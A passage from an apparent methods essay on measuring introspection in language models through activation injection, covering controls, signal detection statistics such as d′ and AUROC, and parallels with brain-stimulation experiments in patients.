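An experimenter can avoid a push towards "yes" by asking a question that doesn't have a yes-or-no answer. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked for that sentence's number. They repeated this with the injection in each position, so always choosing the first sentence would be right only 10% of the time, the same as chance. The model's best accuracy was 88%, at layer 2. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

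So a model whose yes-or-no answers showed no sign of detection could still use information about the injection. Both abilities disappeared with injections at later layers. Activations at the earliest layers are still close to a plain encoding of the words, so adding a vector there is a bit like changing a word in the sentence. The model may find the injected sentence much as it would find one with an out-of-place word. An experimenter could test this by changing a word in one sentence, injecting nothing, and asking the model which sentence contains the injected thought.

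In the fine-tuning paper, Hahami and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, on this task and raised its average score from 9.6% to 60.6%. They say the skill carries over to comparing strengths, which they had not trained the model to do. Its average there rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance is 50%, so the average is little evidence of a general skill. At the best setting, however, the trained model was right every time.

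### Saying "yes" in order to name the concept

A vector for dust makes a model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought gives it a chance to do so. In one version of the experiment, Lindsey also let Opus 4.1 name any concept if it detected nothing, so it had that chance either way. It still succeeded on 9 of 50 trials (18%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%. Needing a chance to mention the concept therefore can't explain most of the usual 20% success rate, but it could explain some of it.

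In Qwen3-235B, this explanation fits the answers badly. When the model claimed a detection and guessed wrong, it usually said "apple", so it wasn't using the claim to start talking about the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald also found that wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, the model claimed to detect a thought about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the injected concept much less. The vector therefore doesn't need to act while the model writes its answer to produce a "yes", but it could still produce one through the results the model stored from the question.

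Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance without recognising its content. They add that its wrong guesses seem unrelated to the injected concept and tend towards concrete, pleasant words, even when guesses of "apple" are excluded. The apparent lack of relation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they instructed the grading model to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "weather" for "lightning". Related guesses were counted as correct, which left only unrelated ones among the wrong guesses. It would be fairer to measure how close every guess is to the injected word, compared with other words from the list, before marking any right or wrong.

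### Random vectors

A random vector disturbs the model without standing for any concept. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 claimed to detect a thought on 9 of 100 trials when he injected random vectors with a large norm, or length. It never did so in 100 trials without an injection, so a meaningless disturbance can sometimes produce the claim. But 9% is less than half the rate at which the model both detected and named real concepts, which suggests that the direction of the vector matters too.

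Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in size. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so about one sixty-fourth of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction that later layers respond to, while a concept vector may lie largely along one of them.

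This could explain a result in the fine-tuning paper. When Hahami and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model with random vectors instead of concept vectors, its average score for finding the right sentence reached only 14.9%. The model may learn something specific to meaningful directions, or the random vectors, at the same lengths, may have disturbed it too little to learn from.

Impact-matched random perturbations remove this ambiguity. The experimenter first measures how much a concept vector changes the model's predictions on some neutral text. One suitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

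D = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the next token is x without the injection, and q(x) is the probability with the injection. The experimenter then increases the strength of a random vector until its average D equals that of the concept vector.

If the model reports the concept vector and the matched random vector equally often, it is probably detecting disruption. If it reports the concept vector more often, disruption alone doesn't explain the difference. But the matched random vector will usually be much longer, and a model that detects length would report it more often, so it is best to add a second random vector with the same length as the concept vector. The unrelated questions are also worth asking with the random vectors, since these can push a model towards "yes" too.

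A vector for another concept also serves as a comparison, because it is as meaningful as the first. In the sweep of 14 open models, the question was about a thought on one named topic, and the injected vector was for either that topic or a very different one. A model that recognised the content should have been more inclined to answer "yes" when the two matched. No model showed a statistically significant increase.

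### A concept suggested by the prompt alone

All the controls so far inject something. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition that uses only text. They tell the model something like "You are obsessed with sushi" or that everything revolves around sushi, then ask what it detects. They used 32 concepts, with 500 samples for each.

The models chose from numbered options instead of saying "yes" or "no", and the order of the options varied, so a push towards the word "yes" can't explain their answers. On the injection trials, Singh and colleagues applied the vector only to the final question, except in Gemma, where the vector had no effect unless they kept applying it during the answer.

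The two-option prompt said that half the trials contained an injected thought and asked whether this was one of them. The three-option version added manipulation of the prompt as an answer. Each version came in two wordings, a plain instruction and a short conversation.

| Model | Two options: injection or nothing | Three options: injection, prompt or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Tells injections from controls in both wordings | Confuses injections with prompt manipulation |
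| Llama-3.1-8B | Tells injections from controls in both wordings | Confuses injections with prompt manipulation |
| Gemma-3-27B | Succeeds only in the conversation wording | Confuses injections with prompt manipulation |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Does not tell injections from controls | Fails here too |

With three options and the conversation wording, Llama-3.1-70B called real injections "injection" about as often as "prompt manipulation". The models often labelled the suggested concepts as injections, even when the prompt identified text as a possible cause.

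Unlike the ordinary experiment, the suggestion trials separate an altered state from a merely unusual one. A sentence about being obsessed with sushi may well put the model in an unusual state without anyone adding anything to its activations. A model that reported only outside changes to its activations would not call this an injection. The models often did, so their success on the ordinary test is better explained by sensitivity to unusual states.

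The result with two options is the weaker evidence. Telling a model to be obsessed with sushi does, in an everyday sense, put a thought into its mind, and "nothing" isn't a good description of that trial either. Adding the third option solves this problem, but the manipulation is in plain view, so a model can label it correctly just by reading the prompt. A model that fails may have misunderstood the task, regardless of what it can detect about itself. The experimenter could check this by showing the model the same prompts as somebody else's transcripts and asking which ones try to steer the conversation.

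Success with three options would also be easy to overrate, because a model could score well without any special knowledge of its activations. It could answer "prompt" whenever it sees a sentence about an obsession, "injection" whenever something else seems odd, and "control" the rest of the time.

Singh and colleagues accept that the ordinary test shows access to something beyond the input, because the text is the same on injection and control trials. They think that no test of answers alone could establish the strong kind of introspection, in which one internal state represents another, and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism inside the model. They don't accuse Lindsey of claiming this strong kind, and they don't conclude that language models can't introspect.

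### Noticing a state without knowing its cause

The best reply is that a system can monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. Two of Fox and Parvizi's patients reported a smell on a sham trial, moments after a real stimulation had produced a similar one. They may have been right about the smell and wrong only about its cause. A sentence about sushi likewise changes a model's activations, as all text does, so a model that then reports an injected thought about sushi may be describing its state correctly but giving the wrong cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge much of this in a footnote, saying that some prompts probably produce states very similar to those caused by injection. If so, even a good monitor could not always tell them apart.

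This is a good defence of the claim that a model's reports depend on its internal state. It doesn't support the content of those reports, which is that a researcher injected a thought. It also doesn't make the suggestion trials positive evidence, because on those trials the model could have got the concept from the text.

A better experiment would combine the two manipulations, suggesting a concept in the prompt on half the trials and independently injecting a vector on half. If the reports track injections, the model should report an injection more often when the vector is added, both with and without the suggestion. Using different concepts in the prompt and the vector, such as sushi and dust, would also show whether the model names the suggested concept or the injected one.

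The experimenter can then look for the feature that sets off the report. Singh and colleagues use the example of a mechanism that responds to the length of the activations, and propose testing cases in which length and intervention come apart. One way is to add the vector and then scale the result back to its original length:

h′ = |h| · (h + αv) / |h + αv|

The activations now point in a new direction, but their length has not increased. In a matching condition, the experimenter lengthens the original activations by the usual amount without adding a vector. A model that reports the change in length but misses the change in direction is responding to length. A model that reports both is responding to more than one kind of abnormality, as a general monitor should. The evidence would be more convincing if the model also used the signal for something other than answering the question, for example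 by becoming less confident in its other answers while the vector was on.

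## Scoring reports against false alarms

Experimenters usually want to compare subjects, prompts or settings, and a controlled experiment gives them a hit rate and a false-positive rate for each. The comparison is easy if one model has more hits and fewer false positives than another. Often one model has more of both, and the result then depends on how the experimenter combines the two rates.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

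Signal detection theory treats each answer as a decision based on noisy evidence. Every trial gives the subject some evidence that something happened, and the subject says "yes" when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Real trials tend to produce more evidence than sham trials, but the amounts overlap, so no threshold separates the two kinds of trial perfectly.

The usual version assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve on both kinds of trial, with the same spread. This is the equal-variance assumption. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from the hit rate H and the false-positive rate F:

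d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The inverse normal function, z, converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A d′ of 0 means the subject says "yes" equally often on real and sham trials. A positive c means the subject leans towards "no", and a negative c means the subject leans towards "yes". *In your eyes*, a study of touch perception in women with symptoms of eating disorders, applies the same formulas to trials with and without a touch, which closely parallel stimulation and sham trials.

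The word "sensitivity" can cause confusion because both doctors and Pearson-Vogel et al. use it for the hit rate alone. A model that answers "yes" on every trial has perfect sensitivity in that sense but a d′ of 0.

### Two invented models

Suppose two models each complete 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. Model A has 20 hits and no false positives, and Model B has 60 hits and 45 false positives.

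Model A's d′ can't be calculated directly, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a count to each of the four cells (hits, misses, false positives and correct rejections). Model A's hit rate becomes 20.5/101, or 20.3%, and its false-positive rate becomes 0.5/101, or 0.5%. Its d′ is therefore −0.83 − (−2.58) = 1.75. The same steps give Model B a d′ of 0.38.

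| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False positives | 0 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| All trials answered correctly | 60% | 57.5% |
| d′ | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| c | 1.71 | −0.06 |

Model B has three times as many hits, but most of them reflect its tendency to answer "yes". The 95% confidence interval for its d′ runs from barely above 0 to about 0.7.

Model A's score is also less certain than it looks. Its d′ would be 2.45 with 200 hits and no false positives in 1,000 trials of each kind, but 1.51 with 10 hits and no false positives in 50. The hit rate is 20% in every case, and the score changes mainly because the correction assumes a lower false-positive rate when there are more trials. If the true false-positive rate were 3%, which finding no false positives in 100 trials doesn't rule out, d′ would be about 1.04. Anyone who reports a d′ based on zero false positives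 should therefore give the counts too.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara uses a slightly different correction, replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. He trained a model to report one kind of intervention, and it answered all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials correctly. The model's d′ of 5.15 is the highest this correction allows with 100 trials of each kind. If both true error rates were 3%, the true d′ would be 3.76.

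Some replies can't be scored as "yes" or "no", and how the experimenter treats them can affect the result more than the correction does. In one of Ferrara's sets of tests, 14.4% of replies were unscorable after an intervention and 11.1% after a sham. Dropping those trials gave a d′ of 0.022, and treating the replies as "no" gave −0.061. It is best to choose the rule in advance and publish the result under both rules.

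### AUROC and unequal spread

Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect separation. The score can be a confidence rating or, in an open model, the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots hit rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies.

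When the only score is a "yes" or "no", the formula is simple:

AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

Model A scores 0.60 and Model B 0.575. This calculation doesn't assume bell curves or need a correction, so a single answer can't change it much, but a single answer can change d′ considerably. In one of Ferrara's experiments, the highest d′ for any type of component was 0.232, from 192 pairs of trials, and the matching AUROC was 0.5026. One "yes" among the 192 interventions and none among the 192 shams would produce exactly these figures. Adding half a count to each cell would raise the d′ from that single answer to 0.38, as high as Model B's. Ferrara sensibly treats the result as chance.

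Graded scores can contain information that the answers don't. Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on every scorable trial, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its average stated confidence was 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham, and the AUROC for confidence was 0.647. This was the largest result among eight models, which makes it somewhat less impressive. The intervention may also have lowered the model's confidence in all its answers. Asking how confident it was about an unrelated fact would test this.

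AUROC is also useful because the equal-variance assumption is doubtful for injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-3-27B, 100 times each. The model detected "garlic" every time and "silk" never. It detected 55 concepts on at least 90% of trials and 63 on none. Because detection rates differ so much between concepts, the evidence probably varies much more on injection trials than on no-injection trials.

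This could change the comparison between the invented models. Suppose the evidence is 2.27 times as widely spread on injection trials as on no-injection trials, and its average is 0.69 standard deviations higher. A strict threshold would then give about 20% hits and almost no false positives, and a lenient one would give about 60% hits and 45% false positives. Models A and B could therefore be the same model under different instructions, even though one d′ is more than four times the other. To find out, the experimenter needs hit and false-positive rates at several thresholds, which can be obtained from confidence ratings or logits.

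### What an instruction changes

If the assumption holds, d′ and c show whether an instruction improved the subject's detection or only made them more willing to say "yes". Here is an invented subject who starts with 30% hits and 5% false positives.

| What the instruction changes | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Criterion only | 52% | 14% | 1.12 | 0.50 |
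| Sensitivity only | 47% | 1.9% | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| Both | 69% | 6.7% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Changing the criterion alone raises the hit rate by 22 percentage points without improving detection. In the last row, false positives are slightly more common than at the start, but the subject is much better at telling the trials apart.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave a Qwen model a document encouraging introspection, which seems to have changed both its sensitivity (d′) and its criterion (c). Without the document, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one, which gives a d′ of 0.13 and a c of 2.81. With the document, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%, so d′ rose to 2.15 and c fell to 1.33. The first d′ is very rough, because the percentages are rounded and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.27, but the increase is far larger than this uncertainty.

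Because these rates are average probabilities, not counts, they need no correction for zeros, and the usual intervals for counts don't apply. The average may also not describe any individual concept well. If the model were almost certain to answer "yes" for four of the nine concepts and "no" for the other five, the average would be about 44%. Calculating d′ for each concept and showing the spread would be better.

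Llama-3.3-70B did worse with the same document. Its false-positive rate of 97% and hit rate of about 73% give a c of −1.24 and a d′ of −1.27. The d′ is negative because the false-positive rate is higher than the hit rate. The model's published accuracy without the document implies a d′ of at least 1.36.

A result from Macar and colleagues is harder to interpret. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma-3-27B, hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The d′ afterwards was 1.81. This was an increase only if the true false-positive rate had been above about 0.12%, and showing that it was below this would take roughly 2,600 trials without a false positive. The removal may therefore have changed only the criterion, which would still fit the researchers' view that refusal training suppresses correct reports.

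The criterion can also include a preference for a particular word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked language models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then asked the reverse question, whether using it was a mistake. Most models seemed reluctant to approve the tool. In 4 of the 16 models tested with both versions, this apparent reluctance was mainly a preference for answering "No".

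Dong and colleagues also found that steering can move the criterion. On another test, a steering vector made a Mistral model call a tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%. The model's criterion, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy dropped slightly.

Using d′ in injection experiments is a problem because it assumes the same threshold on trials with and without an injection. Suppose a vector provides no evidence of an injection but lowers the threshold for answering yes by one standard deviation. The threshold drops only on injection trials, so the formula gives a d′ of exactly 1. A bias toward answering yes can therefore be mistaken for sensitivity, and the experimenter still needs the unrelated questions to detect it.

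### What a "yes" is worth

A surgeon looking at one report wants to know how likely it is to be true. This is its positive predictive value, and it depends on how often there is something to report. If a share p of trials have a real effect, then:

Predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose that 10% of sites evoke something, that patients always report it, and that the false-positive rate is the 6.9% measured at Stanford. Out of 1,000 stimulations at different sites, 100 produce true reports and the other 900 produce about 62 false ones. So 100 of the 162 reports, or 62%, are true, even though patients answer correctly on about 94% of trials. The false-positive rate is uncertain, and as it goes from 4% to 12%, the predictive value (the share of reports that are true) falls from 74% to 48%.

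In Lyu and colleagues' study, about 35% of sites produced a report. If 35% of single stimulations did too, and the false-positive rate stayed the same, about 86% of the reports would be true. So the same patient's reports can be reliable when a responsive part of the brain is stimulated but unreliable when a quiet part is.

Repeating a stimulation makes reports much more reliable if the errors are independent. With 10% of sites responsive, requiring a report on both of two stimulations would raise the predictive value from 62% to 96%. The gain would be smaller if patients repeated their first answer.

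The same arithmetic applies to a model used as an alarm. With the document, the Qwen model's "yes" would be right about 98% of the time if half of all conversations contained an injection, but only about 5% of the time if one in a thousand did.

A model's "no" can be nearly uninformative even when its "yes" is reliable. For example, if a model detects 20% of injections and never gives a false positive, and half the trials include an injection, then 44% of its "no" answers come from injection trials.

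### Choosing between two intervals

Two-interval forced choice avoids most of the trouble with the criterion. Each trial has two marked periods, one with the current and one without, in random order, and the subject has to say which contained the current. Being inclined to say "yes" doesn't help, because the subject must choose one interval. Someone who always picks the first will be right half the time.

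Libet, Pearl and colleagues used this method in *Control of the transition from sensory detection to sensory awareness in man* (1991), with patients who had electrodes in the thalamus to treat severe pain. The researchers stimulated a part of the thalamus that relays touch to the cortex, using trains of 72 pulses per second that lasted up to 750 milliseconds. On every trial, patients chose an interval, even if they had felt nothing, and separately rated their awareness of any sensation.

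Patients chose correctly more than half the time even when the train of pulses was too short for them to report feeling it. The train had to last significantly longer before they reported even an uncertain sensation. Libet and colleagues conclude that the brain can detect a stimulus without awareness, and that a longer train of the same pulses can produce awareness.

The choices are good evidence of detection. The evidence that detection occurred without awareness is weaker, because the awareness ratings still depend on each patient's criterion for reporting a sensation. A patient might feel something too faint to seem worth mentioning, yet use it to choose the right interval. Allowing uncertain ratings reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

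Forced choice also tests the equal-variance assumption. For an unbiased subject who compares the evidence from the two intervals, the share of correct choices equals the AUROC of that evidence. With equal spread, it is:

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the inverse of z. Model A should choose correctly about 89% of the time and Model B about 60%. If the models differ only in their thresholds, both should score about 61%.

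Each forced-choice trial takes two intervals instead of one, and a sensation that lingers from the first can interfere with the second. The method is therefore better suited to testing brief effects at a few important sites than to making a full map. Twenty trials can be enough for a strong effect, since a patient who is guessing gets at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. The patient should describe the sensation separately, because correct choices show only that there was something to detect.

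For a model, the two intervals can be two passages, with the vector applied to one of them. Hahami and colleagues ran a test of this kind with ten sentences. The options can also be injection strengths. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B classified injections as weak, moderate, strong or very strong, and was right up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

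A vector might still make the model favor a passage whatever the question. The experimenter can check by asking the model which passage is better written, or which was added last. If the model picks the injected passage as often as it does when asked about an injection, its choice isn't specifically a report of an injection.

### Repeated trials and small numbers of shams

The usual confidence intervals treat every trial as independent, but trials with the same patient or concept tend to have similar results. Suppose a model always detects 20 of 50 concepts and never detects the other 30, and the experimenter tests each one ten times. The detection rate is 40%, and treating the 500 trials as independent gives an interval from 36% to 44%. But there are only 50 independent results, so the interval for concepts in general runs from about 28% to 54%.

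A standard formula gives the number of independent trials that a clustered set is worth:

Effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number per concept, and ρ measures how similar the results of trials with the same concept are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). In the Gemma results in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the concepts with rates of 0% or at least 90% alone put ρ at about 0.2 or higher. The 50,000 trials are therefore worth at most about 2,400 independent ones for estimating the average over concepts. Testing more concepts is a better use of computing time than repeating the same ones.

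To get a fair interval, one can resample whole patients or concepts with replacement, recalculate the score each time, and measure how much it varies. Ferrara does this with benchmark questions, keeping each intervention paired with its sham. The method fails when there are no errors, because every resample then has the same perfect score. This is why the interval for Ferrara's trained model shrank to a single point.

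Adding up everyone's answers before calculating d′ can make it too low if people have different criteria. Suppose two patients both have a d′ of 2. One is cautious, with 50% hits and 2.3% false positives, and the other says "yes" readily, with 97.7% hits and 50% false positives. Their combined rates give a d′ of only 1.28.

A regression can estimate the average sensitivity while allowing each patient a separate criterion:

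z(P(yes)) = d′ · x − c

Here x is ½ on real trials and −½ on shams, and both d′ and c can vary between patients. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* uses this kind of model for family doctors, who each decided whether to make an urgent referral in 48 written cases. The model accounts for repeated decisions by the same doctor and needs no correction for doctors with no hits or no false alarms.

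Scoring reports against false alarms is particularly useful with neurosurgical patients, who may have only a few shams each. Suppose a patient reports an effect on 8 of 20 real stimulations and none of 4 shams. With half a count added to each cell, d′ is 1.04. One false report would reduce it to 0.28. Even with no false reports, the evidence is weak, because if the current made no difference, all 8 reports would still fall on real trials 17% of the time.

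In a simulation based on his own data, Ferrara estimated that the 95% interval for d′ would be 2.92 units wide with 8 test items, 1.24 with 32 and 0.46 with 256. With 8 items, an experimenter could hardly distinguish Model A from Model B. It makes more sense to publish each patient's counts and estimate d′ for the group than to rank patients by score when one answer could reverse their order.

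## Checking that a negative result is informative

A patient who reports nothing during twenty stimulations may have felt nothing, but the current may also have been too weak to affect the tissue, or the patient may have noticed something too slight or strange to put into words. Likewise, a model that always answers "no" may have detected nothing, or it may have learned to deny having internal states. The experimenter needs evidence beyond the answers themselves to tell these cases apart.

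A positive control is a trial in which the subject should report something if the method works. A separate measurement, such as a recording of brain activity or of the model's activations, can show that the intervention took effect. An equivalence test sets a limit on how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

### A silent region with responsive neighbours

The posteromedial cortex lies on the inner surface of the brain, towards the back. It is a core part of the default mode network, a group of regions active when people turn their attention inwards, such as when remembering something from their own lives. In some theories it has a large role in self-awareness, so one might expect stimulation there to produce striking reports.

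*Direct cortical stimulation of human posteromedial cortex* (Foster and Parvizi, 2017) describes 885 stimulations in 25 epilepsy patients. The current reliably affected movement or bodily sensation just above the region and reliably affected vision just below it. Inside the region, patients reported nothing and the researchers saw no change in behaviour.

The neighbouring sites serve as a positive control. They show that the equipment worked, that this kind of current could affect the cortex, and that patients were able and willing to describe the effects. Without them, the negative result might only mean that the current was too low.

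Positive controls at sites where stimulation causes obvious sensations don't show that patients could have reported any effect of stimulating the posteromedial cortex. A slight difficulty in recalling a holiday is harder to notice than a flash of light or a tingling leg, especially if the patient isn't trying to recall one. A closer positive control would be a site where stimulation causes some subtle change in thought or memory.

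In each patient, Foster and Parvizi also had recordings of silent sites responding while the patient recalled personal memories. The electrodes at those sites were therefore in working tissue involved in the kind of thinking at issue. But the recordings don't show that the current changed activity there. One way to check is to send single pulses through the site and record the responses elsewhere in the brain.

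The count of zero may leave out a few reports. In an earlier analysis of 15 patients, *Functional Mapping of the Posteromedial Cortex in Conscious Human Subjects*, Foster and Parvizi (2012) found that 13.7% of stimulations inside the region produced effects, compared with over 60% outside it. All the effects inside resembled those from neighbouring sites, so Foster and Parvizi concluded that the current had spread to those sites. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would lead them to dismiss a real motor or sensory effect of the region.

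Some of those reports may also have been false. In the 2012 analysis, 128 stimulations inside the region had no effect. At the 6.9% false-positive rate that Fox and Parvizi later measured at the same hospital, 128 stimulations would produce about nine false reports, so a count of zero in the larger study is surprisingly low. Perhaps the researchers set aside reports that did not recur, which would be sensible for mapping but could also remove a faint real effect.

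Later work shows that the result should be read narrowly. In *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023), all nine patients had dissociative changes in their sense of their body or of space when researchers stimulated specific sites in the anterior precuneus. These sites are in the same part of the brain but outside the default mode network. If none of 25 patients responds, the true response rate is at most 11%, with 95% confidence. That is incompatible with nine out of nine, so chance can't explain the difference between the two studies. The most likely explanation is the exact position of the electrodes.

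Giving patients a task may also reveal effects that they don't report. *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking* reports that performance on a creative thinking task changed when surgeons stimulated sites in each patient's own default network. The paper suggests that Foster and Parvizi may have found nothing because they lacked a suitable task or individually chosen targets. The study was small and covered only the left hemisphere. It also doesn't contradict Foster and Parvizi's result, because people can do worse on a task without noticing any change.

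### Setting a limit on a missed effect

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Suppose a patient says "yes" on 5 of 20 real trials and 3 of 20 shams. The difference of 10 percentage points is far from significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −11 to 31 points, so the experiment hasn't ruled out a difference of 30 points.

For an equivalence test, the experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference small enough to ignore, and then tests whether the data reject both a true difference above the margin and one below minus the margin. At the usual 5% level, both are rejected if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and the margin. If the subject says "yes" about 10% of the time on both kinds of trial, ruling out a difference of 10 points takes at least 50 trials of each kind, and ruling out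 5 points takes about 200 of each.

The experimenter can also work backwards and report the smallest margin that the data support. For AUROC, where chance is 0.5, this is:

Smallest margin = |AUROC − 0.5| + z · SE

Here SE is the standard error of the AUROC, and z is 1.645 for a 5% test.

### Eight models and 78,000 measurements

Ferrara used this method in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), which also includes a positive control and a direct measure of the intervention. He tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and made over 78,000 measurements.

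Each test starts with an item from an ordinary benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. Ferrara alters the model's activations while it processes the item, mostly by zeroing or scaling existing values. He then asks the model whether its computation changed, how sure it is, where the change was and what kind of thing changed. He also runs the same item as a sham, with a random vector, and with an unaltered copy of the model that is given only the text.

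No model reliably distinguished the interventions from the shams. Each pair in the table consists of one intervention and one sham on the same item, both with readable answers.

| Set of tests | Models | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many strengths, one layer | 2 | 11,216 | AUROC 0.5007 |
| One layer, mostly one strength | 8 | 508 | d′ 0.00 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.04) |
| Several layers and kinds of component | 3 | 1,113 | AUROC 0.5036 |

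In the largest set, the standard error was about 0.022 percentage points of AUROC. The smallest margin at the 5% level is therefore 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.022, or about 0.11 points. Ferrara's headline bound of 0.15 points uses a much stricter level. Under that bound, the hit rate exceeded the false-positive rate by less than 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to be useful in practice.

This bound limits how much the answers reveal, though, not how much the subject detected. A patient who said "no" ten thousand times would give an equally tight bound, whatever they had felt. The bound comes only from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and both hardly varied their answers. In the eight-model tests, Qwen never reported a change on either kind of trial, while Mistral reported one on 94.9% of interventions and 89.5% of shams.

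The bound also depends on Ferrara's decision to leave out any pair that contains an unreadable reply. Counting unreadable replies as "no change" instead moves d′ in the largest set from 0.004 to −0.122, because replies were more often unreadable after an intervention. The uncertainty from this choice is far greater than the standard error, so quoting the 0.15 points without mentioning that uncertainty would be misleading.

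### Whether there was anything to report

To check that the interventions had taken effect, Ferrara trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. After training on 144 examples, the probe correctly classified 46 of 48 new ones for Qwen (95.8%) and 36 of 48 for Mistral (75.0%). It never did as well in 200 retrainings with shuffled labels. At later layers, it classified all 48 correctly for both models.

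Ferrara concludes that the information is in the model but gets lost before the verbal report. The probe supports only the first claim. It averages the activations over the whole prompt, including the tokens he altered, so its success at later layers doesn't show that the information had reached the last token, where the model begins its answer. Even if it had, the model might be unable to use it. Similarly, the current in a patient's brain shows up clearly on the recording, but this doesn't mean that the patient had the information and failed to report it.

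His positive control was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that he trained on 400 random directions to report an intervention. The trained copy then classified every trial correctly with 100 new directions, for a d′ of 5.15. This rules out a broken scoring system and shows that the model can learn to make such reports. But the training used the same layer and type of intervention as the final test, which replaced the activations of the first three tokens with a random direction. A control with a perfect score also can't show whether the method would detect a weak ability. Adding weaker interventions that the trained model reports only 60% of the time would be useful.

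The results from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence that a subject can register something its answers don't show. The model's answer was always that nothing had changed, but its confidence separated interventions from shams with an AUROC of 0.647, which was almost the same when Ferrara counted the unreadable replies.

### Reports of random vectors

In seven of the eight models, Ferrara found more reports of a change with the random vector than with the intended intervention, which fits badly with the headline.

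| Model | Intervention | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| Phi-4 | 29.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 71.1% |

GLM-4-9B reported a change on only 4 of 88 sham trials (4.5%). Compared with that rate, 38% gives a d′ of about 1.4, which many injection studies would count as detection. Ferrara takes these reports as a response to general disturbance. That may be right, but he didn't ask unrelated questions while the random vector was active, so the vector could also have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Either way, the reports changed with the model's internal state for one kind of intervention.

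Further conclusions are hard to draw from the comparison because Ferrara closely matched the random vector's effect to the intervention's in only one model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the random vector shifted the model's predictions by 0.231 on his measure, against 0.234 for the intervention. In Mistral, its effect was about 40% too large (0.080 against 0.057). For the other six models, he used a standard length without matching the effect, so the random vector may have been more disruptive than the intervention.

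He acknowledges this and several other gaps. The text-only observer was the weakest of the three he had planned. The smallest Qwen model and a DeepSeek model gave unreadable replies on roughly 80% to 90% of trials. When asked where the change was, models declined to name a layer on 967 of 1,184 trials and gave a number on only 88, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could locate it. An attempt to get spontaneous remarks about the change produced no usable pairs in 1,344 measurements.

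Under Ferrara's own rules, a null result of this kind doesn't show that a model lacks all introspective access. The abstract therefore overstates the results when it describes them as showing that current open models are unable to introspect.

### Why other experiments found detection

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B has produced both kinds of result. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed the model ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them, and asked which position, if any, had changed.

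| Llama 3.1 8B | *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changes to existing activations at one layer | A concept vector added at one token |
| Layer and strength | Fixed in advance | Chosen for the best results in earlier trials |
| Question | Whether the computation changed | Which position changed, or none |
| Scoring | Written answers, 29% to 53% unreadable | The permitted answer with the highest logit |
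| Result | AUROC 0.482 from 56 pairs | 27% to 72% correct, with 10% expected by chance |

The negative result for this model comes from only 56 pairs, so the test may have missed a moderate ability. The positive result is a best case, because Zou and colleagues drew their test concepts from the 300 that the model had located most accurately in earlier trials, though they used new tokens for the final test.

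They also ran the check that Hahami and colleagues' ten-sentence task lacked. When they put the concept word itself in one position and injected nothing, models rarely picked that position. When they injected random vectors of the same length, models did no better than chance. The models were therefore doing more than finding an odd word or a large disturbance.

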